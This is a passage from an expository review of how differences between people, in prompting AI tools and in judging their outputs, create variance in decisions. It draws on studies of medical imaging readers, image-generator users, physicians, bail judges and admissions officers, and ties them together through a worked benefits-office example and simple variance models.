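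Passing this test doesn't prove that a model is stable, because a model whose outlines change unpredictably also passes. When one student marked the same slice twice with a point, the two SAM2.1 T outlines had an average agreement score of only about 80, compared with 88 for nnInteractive with a point and a box. In one wrist scan, SAM2.1 T produced outlines with an agreement score of only 72.5 from two points that were very close together.

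### Unclear edges and unsteady hands

Two people's boxes can differ because they disagree about where the organ ends or because somebody's hand slipped. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, separate these causes in an equation:

Var(outline) ≈ E_B[Var_Δ(S(I, B + Δ))] + Var_B[S(I, B)]

S is the model, I is the image, B is the box a user means to draw, and Δ is a small slip in drawing it. The first term, local sensitivity, is the average variance that slips cause around an intended box. The second term, prompt ambiguity, is the variance that remains when all users draw exactly the boxes they intend, because they intend different boxes.

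For small differences, the ambiguity term is roughly the variance of people's boxes multiplied by the square of the model's sensitivity. Suppose the widths of users' boxes have a standard deviation of 2 mm, and each extra millimetre enlarges the outlined area by 3%. The area then has a standard deviation of about 6%. Either a more consistent team or a less sensitive model could halve that figure. Tests with machine-made paraphrases measure only the model's sensitivity, not how much people's prompts vary.

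Germani and colleagues applied the idea to MRI scans of the uterus and bladder from 175 patients, using the models MobileSAM and MedSAM. They measured local sensitivity as the smallest change to a box that alters the outline by more than a set amount. To measure ambiguity, they trained a neural network to predict where a box might lie on each image and calculated how widely its predictions spread.

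The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so an image with a blurred organ edge was no more likely than others to be sensitive to slips. Both problems were associated with poor outlines. For MobileSAM on the bladder scans, the average match with the hand-drawn outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 when both problems were mild and 0.29 when both were severe.

No users took part in the study, although the paper calls prompt ambiguity "inter-user variability". Each image had one reference box, based on a single hand-drawn outline. The spread of the network's predictions reflects how hard it is to predict that box from the image, which may not match how much two doctors would disagree. The study therefore doesn't measure how much of the variance comes from the person. A design like the CT study's could measure both terms directly, because hidden repeats capture slips, while comparisons between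 students capture both slips and differences in intention.

### Describing a picture in words

People can differ in many more ways when they write than when they click. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to reproduce a picture as closely as possible with an image generator. Each participant received one of 15 target pictures and was randomly assigned OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned a bonus. The analysis covers 1,893 people, who took part in December 2023.

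A program scored each image's similarity to the target. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged the scores, which removes about nine-tenths of the sampling variance. No person judged the images for the score, so the result depends on prompting, although participants did look at each image before writing their next prompt.

People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model:

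| Prompts written with | Run on | Change in similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | (baseline) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (may be chance) |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |

The new model with the old prompts achieved about half of the total gain. The other half came from prompts that people wrote after seeing what the new model could do. People were assigned to models at random, so the gain can't be due to better writers choosing the better model. The newer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so a prompt that's good for one version isn't necessarily good for another. If the benefits office upgraded its chatbot and Brandt kept her old habits while Eklund experimented, the upgrade could create a new difference between them.

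Changed prompts mattered much less in a second experiment, in which 1,857 people designed logos for fictional organisations in 2025. The changes in prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain from DALL-E 3, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks, since copying a picture gives people a definite target and designing a logo doesn't. The scoring may also have contributed, because an AI judge compared the logos and could have rewarded polished drawing more than a well-described idea. Human raters weren't an easy alternative, because they often disagreed about which logo was better.

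When GPT-4 silently rewrote people's prompts in the copying task, the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, apparently because it added details that weren't in the target. The rewriting made no clear difference to the logos.

The "half" in the copying experiment is a share of the average gain, not of the variance between people. The total gain was only 0.19 standard deviations, which accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores if half the participants use each model (0.19²/4). The rest comes from differences between target pictures, between people and between one person's attempts, which the study doesn't separate.

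### Why a better model might narrow the gap

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how users' skill combines with a model's ability. Quality is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompts. Each unit of effort costs k, and users stop when more effort is no longer worth it. This happens when θs·e^(−θsx) = k, so the quality they reach is

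Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

When the cost is 0.05 and the model's capacity is 0.5, a user with a skill of 0.4 reaches a quality of 0.75, and one with a skill of 0.8 reaches 0.875. If the capacity doubles to 1, they reach 0.875 and about 0.94. The gap between them halves because both are now closer to the maximum of 1.

The copying experiment is consistent with this prediction. The upgrade to DALL-E 3 raised the lowest similarity scores by about 0.022 and the highest by only about 0.010. Low scores on the logo task also rose more than high ones. But these figures come from comparing the two groups' score distributions, not from tracking individuals, so they don't prove that the weakest prompters gained most. The formula is an illustration, and multiplying skill by capacity is an assumption.

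### Four ways to give a chatbot a case

A physician who consults a chatbot still has to give the final answer, so the result depends on judging as well as prompting. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, interviewed 22 American physicians who had worked on written cases with GPT-4, a model from 2023. They grouped the physicians' approaches by how much of the case went into the chatbot:

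| Approach | What the physician enters | A common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | It is quick and gives a detailed answer |
| Selective copy-paster | Some sections | Too much text might overwhelm the chatbot |
| Summariser | A summary in their own words | Irrelevant details might mislead it |
| Searcher | A short question | They need only one or two facts |

In the benefits office, Brandt pastes the whole case into the chatbot, while Farah summarises it first. One physician who summarised cases did not want to hand over all the thinking. Another noticed that the chatbot picked up details from the full text that the summary had missed. Some newcomers discovered only during the exercise that they could paste in a whole case.

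Siden and colleagues then classified the chat logs from two earlier randomised trials, which covered 95 diagnostic cases handled by 22 physicians and 158 treatment cases handled by 42. They expected physicians who entered more of the case to score higher. In earlier work, a chatbot given the full case and a structured prompt had done better alone than physicians who had access to it. But no approach was associated with higher scores for either kind of case.

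This is weak evidence that the approach makes no difference, because the physicians chose it themselves. Interviewees often typed a short question when they already knew most of the answer. If physicians in the trials did the same, the searchers' scores would be high partly because their cases were easier, which could hide a real advantage of entering the full text. Physicians could also use their own knowledge and their usual reference works, so a poor prompt hurt them less than it would hurt someone who relied on the chatbot. The researchers also wanted to classify the style of the instructions but couldn't identify it reliably in the logs, so the classification covers only the amount of text.

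A physician's approach can also change from case to case. Nine of the 22 interviewees used more than one approach over just three cases, some because they were experimenting and others because they thought a particular case called for it. A researcher who labelled each physician after a single case would mistake some variation between occasions, and some reactions to the case, for lasting differences between people.

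The statistical model included a random term for each physician, like the operator term in the benefits office. The term was included to make the comparison of approaches fair, and the article's main text doesn't report its size. So the finding is about four groups of prompts, within which scores varied widely, not about how much physicians differ.

### Where patients lost information

Members of the public have less medical knowledge to use when a chatbot's answer is poor. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, participants read a description of symptoms, then said what might be wrong and how urgently they would seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or any source they liked.

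| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% | – |
| Participant's final answer | Under 35% | Under 45% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either question than people who used their own sources.

For naming the condition, the loss between the conversation and the final answer was at least as large as the loss from prompting, so better prompting alone would not have closed the gap. When a reply lists several possible conditions, the participant still has to pick the right one. The split between the two losses is approximate, because some participants may have named a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

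The models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time even when given the full scenario, and adding a person raised the error rate by only about 12 percentage points. Testing only the level of care would have suggested that the models were responsible for most of the errors, while testing only the condition would have suggested that the users were.

The trial did not measure how much of the variance came from the participants. If about 35% of the final answers include a relevant condition, then at most about 45% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65), one of two participants given the same scenario would include one and the other would not. The figure would be lower if some scenarios were much easier than others. Some of that disagreement would come from the participants and some from the chatbot's random sampling.

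### Ability alone and ability with AI

If the people who do best alone also do best with AI, an employer can use people's ordinary work to predict who will use the tool well. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested whether the same people do best in both cases, using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without a chatbot. They used item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Someone who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability estimate than someone who answers the same number of easy ones correctly.

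A simplified model of this kind has one equation for each condition:

log-odds of a correct answer alone = θᵢ − bⱼ

log-odds of a correct answer with AI = κᵢ + aₘ − bⱼ

Here θ is person i's ability when working alone, κ is the same person's ability when working with AI, b is the difficulty of question j, and a is the contribution of AI model m. If θ and κ measured the same ability, one number per person would be enough.

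Suppose Brandt and Dube both have a θ of 0, so each has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 without AI. With a chatbot that contributes 1.3, Brandt, whose κ is 0.5, has an 86% chance, and Dube, whose κ is −0.5, has a 69% chance. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their work without AI.

In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, only six more than the 23-point gain from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and far weaker model.

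The data also supported two abilities rather than one. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report the comparison using expected log predictive density, which measures how much probability a statistical model assigns to answers that weren't used to fit it. The model with two abilities scored 50.9 higher than the model with one, a difference of about five times the standard error. This is good evidence that the second ability exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance comes from differences in that ability. The two abilities can also be related, since people who were better at solving problems alone still had the best results with AI overall.

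### What predicts success with AI

Riedl and Weidmann found that the main predictor of how well people work with AI is theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and thinks. People with more of it did better with AI, but no better alone. In the benefits office, a caseworker with this ability might realise that the chatbot has no information about which employers are late with payslips, and provide it. Perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment in the same person, and these changes affected the quality of the AI's replies. Some of the effect is therefore occasion variation rather than a stable difference between operators.

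Riedl and Rosas conclude that people gain nothing from AI when their theory of mind is zero on the study's scale. The estimated gain is close to zero, at −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are log-odds, as is usual in item response models, a gain of 0.70 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 67%. People with a strong theory of mind may also write more clearly or try harder, so training others in perspective-taking wouldn't necessarily help them gain as much from AI.

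Riedl and Rosas argue that users didn't simply copy the AI's answers, because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, by 0.80 on the same scale. That would raise a 30% chance of answering correctly to about 49%. People who gained a lot on those questions tended to gain a lot on the others too. But part of the improvement could come from having a second attempt at a question, which might help even without AI.

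The study also tested whether some people benefit more on hard questions and others on easy ones. Allowing for this difference did not improve the predictions. If the same were true in the benefits office, a manager could describe each caseworker's skill with the chatbot by a single number. But this check would miss Farah's distrust of claims with irregular income, because such claims may be easy or hard.

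The people with the lowest ability received the largest boost. Much of this may be due to the arithmetic of percentages rather than to AI reducing differences between people. Adding 1.3 to everyone's log-odds raises a 30% chance by 31 points but an 80% chance by only 14, because the stronger person has less room to improve. The gap in ability is unchanged, but the gap in percentage points shrinks and would widen again on harder questions.

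### Experienced users

The chatbots in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and there appear to be no published replications with 2026 models. More recent data come from usage logs. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for the chatbot Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The conversations took place between 5 and 12 February 2026, around the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

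Claude itself read the conversations and decided whether each had succeeded. The gap between experienced and newer users depended on what the analysis held constant:

| Comparison | Advantage of experienced users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow type of task | About 3 points |
| Also with the same model, kind of use and country | About 4 points |

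Experienced users use the chatbot for different work, which explains part of their advantage, as the second row shows. They have more work-related conversations and fewer personal ones. They are also more likely to revise a result with Claude and less likely to hand over the whole task. Anthropic suggests that people may learn through use how to get what they want from the model.

The comparison can't establish that users learn with experience. People who signed up early may have been more technical from the start, and those who got poor results may have left before February, leaving only satisfied users in the experienced group. The groups' requests may also differ in difficulty, even within a narrow task type such as valuing a company. Claude, which grades the conversations, can assess whether a conversation ends well but usually not whether the advice worked afterwards. It may also rate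 clearer or more educated writing too highly, which could favor experienced users, whose prompts required more years of schooling to understand.

If the advantage is real, it explains very little of the variation in success. With equal numbers of experienced and new users and a success rate between a half and two-thirds, a gap of 4 points accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance. That figure reflects only six months of experience and leaves out other differences between users, since two equally experienced people can have very different habits. Even large differences between users would account for a small share of the variance, because chance has a large effect on a yes-or-no outcome. If users' success rates averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, someone one standard deviation above the average would succeed 70% of the time and someone one below it 50%, yet differences between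 users would account for only about 4% of the variance (0.01/0.24).

The logs also show how often people choose each configuration, which prompt sensitivity tests do not. Paying users of Claude's app can select any of its models, and 51% of their usage went to Opus, the most capable class. A choice between two options produces the most variance when the split is even, and this one nearly is. Some of that variance reflects sensible matching of model to task, since people chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. The figures don't show how often two people with the same task would choose different models.

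To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would need to follow people from their first conversations and include those who later leave. It expects to distinguish the explanations better as it collects more data.

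## How people differ in using the same output

Suppose the manager no longer has caseworkers prompt the AI themselves. The office's software now runs each claim once through a fixed prompt and shows the result to whoever opens the file. All six caseworkers see a 47 for the cleaner. Dube still edits it to 49 and refuses the claim, and Castillo still enters 55 and pays it. The remaining variance comes from differences in how people judge the same output.

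Most of the evidence on this stage comes from studies of radiologists and judges. They mainly use image classifiers and scoring formulas, which always give the same output for the same case, so sampling variation rarely confounds comparisons between people.

### Radiologists who gained and radiologists who lost

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. Each radiologist read 60 of the 324 patient cases and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, such as fluid in the lungs. Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between each probability and the reference answer. A radiologist's gain is their average error without AI minus their average error with it.

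The gains ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points, so some radiologists did worse with AI. On the broad question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the gains ranged from −8.9 to +5.6. Part of this spread is luck, because each gain was measured on a few dozen cases. To offset some of it, Yu and colleagues moved each radiologist's estimate towards the average. After that, the half who gained most still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. These changes nearly cancel out, so anyone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the AI made almost no difference.

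A hospital would like to know in advance who belongs to which half. The researchers tried to predict this from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. Even combined, these factors did not identify who would gain more. The radiologists the statistical model predicted would gain less improved by 0.09 points, while those it predicted would gain more improved by 0.07.

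The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists worse overall and on half of the individual findings. This may help explain why experience predicted so little, since an experienced radiologist has less to gain from a correct prediction but may also be better at spotting a wrong one. Some of the spread may also come from the cases rather than the radiologists, because each radiologist saw fewer than a fifth of the cases and some probably saw more of the AI's mistakes than others did.

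### How luck imitates a pattern

Weaker readers can appear to gain the most from AI, as many people expect, even when they don't. This happens because each reader's error without AI is used both to measure how weak the reader is and to calculate the gain.

Suppose the AI has no effect on anybody. A radiologist's measured error is t + e without AI and t + e′ with it, where t is the radiologist's true average error and e and e′ are luck. The gain is then e − e′. Radiologists who had bad luck without AI look weak, and because their luck is usually more ordinary the next time, they also seem to improve. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If we plot gain against error without AI, the line through the points has a slope of

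slope = Var(e) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

If luck accounts for 30% of the variance in measured error, the slope of apparent improvement against initial error is 0.3. A radiologist whose initial error is 10 points higher than a colleague's will appear to gain 3 points more from a tool that has no effect.

When Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's weakness and gain from AI on the same cases, the slope relating gain to weakness was 0.31, or 0.36 after adjusting for measurement error, and both were highly significant. They then measured weakness and gain on separate sets of cases, so that a run of bad luck could affect only one of them. The slope remained positive but was no longer distinguishable from zero. Weaker radiologists may still have gained somewhat more, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

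The benefits office could easily make this mistake. If the manager gives extra help to the caseworkers who had the most decisions overturned last month, their results will probably improve whether or not the help works.

### A different gain for each person

The variance model for the benefits office gives each caseworker a level. To describe people who benefit differently from AI, it also needs a gain for each person:

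log-odds of a correct decision = case + aᵢ + (b + sᵢ) × AI

AI is 1 when person i has help and 0 otherwise. The term aᵢ is how much better or worse than average the person performs without help, b is the average gain from help, and sᵢ is how far the person's gain is from that average. Statisticians call sᵢ a random slope because, on a graph of performance with and without help, each person's line has its own steepness.

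Without AI, the variance between people is Var(a). With AI it becomes

Var(a) + Var(s) + 2 × Cov(a, s)

Var(s) can't be negative, so AI widens the differences between people unless the covariance is negative enough to offset it. That requires weaker people to gain considerably more than stronger ones. A false pattern of this kind, caused by regression to the mean, is dangerous because it would suggest that AI is narrowing the differences within a team when it isn't.

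Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, estimated these quantities in an experiment with 232 people recruited online. Participants read conversations with a chatbot and decided whether its last reply was toxic. They always saw a verdict from one group of human annotators. For some conversations they also saw a hint from ComplLLM, a version of the small language model Qwen3-8B trained to point out what such a verdict misses, for example that the reply promotes violence. Other conversations came with hints from an older method, HypotheSAEs, or with a bare AI verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic". Each person judged seven conversations under each condition.

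| Help | Average accuracy | What varies between people | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49.8% | Starting level | 0.10 |
| HypotheSAEs hints | 48.0% | Gain | 0.13 |
| Bare AI verdict | 48.2% | Gain | 0.28 |
| ComplLLM hints | 60.9% | Gain | 0.46 |

Without AI, the participants performed nearly alike. ComplLLM's hints raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.45 on average, but the gain varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Suppose an average participant would get a conversation right 50% of the time without AI. With the hints, the chance rises to 61% for someone with an average gain and 71% for someone one standard deviation above it, but stays at 50% for someone one standard deviation below. If the gains follow a bell curve, about one person in six does worse with the hints.

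Useful AI assistance can create operator variance where there was hardly any. The variance between people grows from 0.01 to about 0.22 if starting level and gain are unrelated, and would still grow to 0.13 with the strongest possible negative correlation between the two.

The bare verdict didn't improve accuracy on average, but the estimated spread of gains suggests that it helped some people and misled others. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.51.

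The 0.10 probably understates how much the participants differ. Without AI, they were right only about half the time, no better than chance, and people who are guessing get similar results whatever their ability. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched the majority view of a larger pool of annotators, so a participant with unusual opinions about toxicity could understand the hints perfectly well and still gain little from them.

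### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail decisions made by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. A simple algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions, then recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

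A judge can override the algorithm because of a level difference, such as being stricter with everyone, or a pattern difference, such as thinking a particular defendant is more dangerous than the score indicates. To isolate skill at picking the right defendants, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, about 14% of them would commit misconduct. The misconduct rate is about four percentage points higher under the judge, and strictness can't be the reason, because both release the same number of people.

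The 14% is hard to measure, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers solved this with the court's rota, which in effect assigns defendants to judges at random within each type of shift and period. Judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The calculation has three steps:

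1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score. For each judge, plot the share of them the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how many of these defendants would commit misconduct if all of them went free.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

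Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually needs little extending.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error: 6 percentage points). Their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 points on average. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error: 14 points) would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random. After an adjustment for noise, judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, so the differences between judges mostly reflect stable traits rather than luck.

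The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. A judge who cares much more about violence than about missed court dates could look unskilled while doing what they intend. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. With a more cautious method of extending the lines, the share was at least 87%.

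### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the researchers divided the judges into those who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The second group contains the judges who beat the algorithm and probably some who did not, which makes the comparison between the groups less clear.

The better group did not override the AI less often than the other group, and the two groups had similar years of experience, politics and legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background made a clear difference.

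Both groups of judges used the information the algorithm had, such as criminal records, in nearly the same way. When the researchers predicted each group's decisions from that information alone, the predicted decisions led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than their predicted ones, while the other judges' had worse results. The groups therefore probably differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

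The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people for whom court staff had noted a warning sign, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct. After news that a different defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Giving too much weight to addresses adds pattern differences, and reacting to an unrelated arrest adds occasion variation.

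In the benefits office, Castillo and Farah both override the assistant because of something it lacks. Castillo knows the cleaner's employer, and Farah distrusts irregular income. The manager can't tell from the number of overrides which of them improves on the assistant, and would need to find out what the claimants deserved.

### Uneven adherence

Judges respond to an algorithm's recommendations as well as to its information about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright studied a reform in Kentucky, where judges could already see an algorithm's risk level for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail when the risk was low or moderate. The recommendation alone increased these lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright suggests that the recommendation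 protected judges from blame, because a judge who follows official advice shares the responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime.

An earlier version of Albright's study found that some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Judges were also more likely to override the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). To the extent that judges share this tendency, it is a bias that a study measuring only differences between judges would miss.

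The same judge can also follow a tool more closely at some times than at others, which is called occasion variation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most research treats a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait.

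Sometimes the output barely affects the decision. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, which came from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If decisions don't follow the score, differences in how people prompt a tool can't affect applicants much either.

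The result still doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in, so an effect at the upper end would equal about a quarter of their chance of admission. The average also can't show whether some officers relied on the score while others reacted against it.

### Does AI narrow disagreement?

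Gains that differ between people can push a group apart or pull it together. Three small medical studies measured what happened to agreement:

| Task | Readers | Cases | When readers saw the AI's output | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures in children | 5 | 82 X-rays | From the start, in a second session | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prostate cancer | 6 | 100 patients | Right after their own reading | 0.58 | 0.57 |
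| Outlining lung tumours | 9 | 10 patients | While drawing | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The first two rows show Fleiss' kappa. The third shows the average overlap between a clinician's outline and the group's consensus, so it can't be compared with the others.

*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of narrowing. It tested a model based on YOLOv11, an object detector that draws a box around a suspected fracture. With the model's help, the AUCs of two senior radiologists barely changed, rising from about 0.87 to 0.88, while the average AUC of a junior radiologist and two emergency physicians rose from 0.74 to 0.82. The gap between the best and worst reader shrank from 0.16 to 0.10. Weaker readers gained more, which is the negative covariance between unaided performance and gain that narrowing requires.

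Huo and colleagues grouped readers by job and experience rather than by their scores in the first session, so regression to the mean is a less likely explanation than it would be in a comparison of high and low scorers. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone worked without AI first and with it four weeks later, and juniors may have had more to learn from the first session. The result also conflicts with that of Yu and colleagues, who found in a much larger group that experience didn't predict who gained.

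For prostate scans, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, found no clear change in agreement. Readers used a commercial Siemens tool and scored each patient's most suspicious area on a five-point scale. They settled on a score before the AI's output appeared and then changed only 35 of 600 scores (6%), so agreement could hardly have changed much. Inexperienced readers responded more to the tool, with residents making 19 of the changes, readers with intermediate experience nine, and experts seven. These changes were not always improvements, since five of the 15 scores that readers lowered belonged to patients who had significant cancer.

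Ponsiglione and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same tool in which kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36. That study had a break between the sessions with and without AI, so readers didn't have a fresh opinion of their own to defend. It also used a different version of the scoring scale and a different reference standard. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

In *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* (Trimpl, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), clinicians outlined the tumour on one or a few slices of a scan. The tool then suggested outlines for the remaining slices, which the clinicians could correct. Because the suggestions depended on each clinician's own drawing, clinicians could receive different suggestions, so the study covers how they prompted the tool as well as how they judged its output.

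The improvement in overlap was statistically significant for only one of the ten patients. But when measured point by point along the tumour's surface, the outlines moved closer together where clinicians disagreed most. An overall overlap score can miss a local improvement like this because clinicians agree on most of the tumour's edge, and that part dominates the average. On several scans, part of the lung had collapsed and looked much like tumour, which may explain why clinicians differed so much on them.

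### Agreement by copying

Agreement may rise because people are judging better or because they are copying the tool. Suppose each caseworker decides 80% of claims correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two caseworkers then agree on 68% of claims (0.8² + 0.2²). The office gives them an assistant that is right only 70% of the time, and each of them copies its answer on a random half of the claims. Agreement rises to 73%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

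The harm is concentrated in the claims the assistant gets wrong, where the caseworkers' accuracy drops from 80% to 40%. Accuracy on these claims is therefore a better test for copying than overall agreement. In the hip study, juniors could have improved just by copying the model, because its AUC of 0.87 was much higher than theirs. If they did, their patients would still benefit on average, but the juniors would not catch the model's mistakes.

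To find the claims that the tool gets wrong, researchers need reference answers that don't share its errors. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference answers matters. 51 Hungarian high-school students decided whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. The AI was a deliberately imperfect classifier that matched the labels in a public image repository on 70% of these X-rays. It had been trained on other images with labels from the same repository.

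When the students' answers were scored against the repository's labels, AI clearly improved their accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images independently and judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy by the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and that gain was not statistically significant in the main test.

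In the AI session, students recorded a decision before seeing the classifier's output and another one afterwards, so Baltay and colleagues could count how often it changed their minds for better or worse:

| Images | Reference answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 184 | 59 |
| 23 indeterminate | Repository | 116 | 26 |
| 27 others | Repository | 68 | 33 |
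| 27 others | Panel | 61 | 40 |

Most of the apparent benefit came from images on which the panel could not give a definite answer. On these, the classifier moved students towards the repository's labels, which it had been trained to reproduce. A researcher using only those labels would count this as better judgment, although the students may only have been adopting the repository's way of labelling borderline knees.

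The panel's answers aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because its three members often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale and 0.38 on arthritis versus no arthritis. In the table, results on the 27 clearer images are fairly similar for both sets of reference answers, so leaving out the borderline images mattered more than relabelling the rest.

The choice of reference answers also changed which students seemed good at the task. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but the association reversed and was no longer significant when they were scored against the panel's grades. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from 51 students. The manager of the benefits office faces a similar problem. If the "correct" scores come from the same old decisions that shaped the assistant, the caseworkers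 who copy it most will tend to look like its most skilful users.

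## What narrows the spread, and at what cost

The manager now wants the six caseworkers to agree more often. The office could give them all the same prompt, train them, have two people score each claim, or ask for their judgments in a different way. These measures reduce different parts of the variance, and some can make the average score worse.

### When less variance means more error

Suppose a claim deserves a score of t, and the caseworkers' scores for it average m. A caseworker who enters x is off by x − t, which equals (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring this gives

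(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

When we average over all caseworkers, the middle term disappears because x − m averages zero. The rest is

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The level and pattern variance components in the office add up to 40. If caseworkers who write their own prompts score claims 2 points too low on average, the mean squared error is 40 + 2² = 44. A shared template that cuts the variance to 10 reduces this error if its bias is less than √(44 − 10), or about 5.8 points. With a bias of 4 points, the error falls to 10 + 16 = 26. With a bias of 7 points, it rises to 10 + 49 = 59.

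A lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee fewer wrong refusals. Take a claim that deserves 55, and suppose that every bias is downwards. Occasion and sampling variation add another 20 to the variance in each row, which affects the last two columns:

| Way of working | Bias | Operator variance | Mean squared error | One caseworker refuses | Two caseworkers both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
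| Own prompts | 2 | 40 | 44 | 35% | 12% |
| Better template | 4 | 10 | 26 | 43% | 18% |
| Worse template | 7 | 10 | 59 | 64% | 41% |

The better template produces smaller errors overall but raises this claimant's chance of refusal, because it moves the average score closer to the threshold of 50. For a claim that deserves 65, the template lowers the chance of refusal from 5% to 2%.

The last column matters to a claimant who asks for a second opinion. When everyone uses the same template, they tend to make the same errors, so a colleague is likely to repeat the first person's mistake.

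### One prompt for everybody

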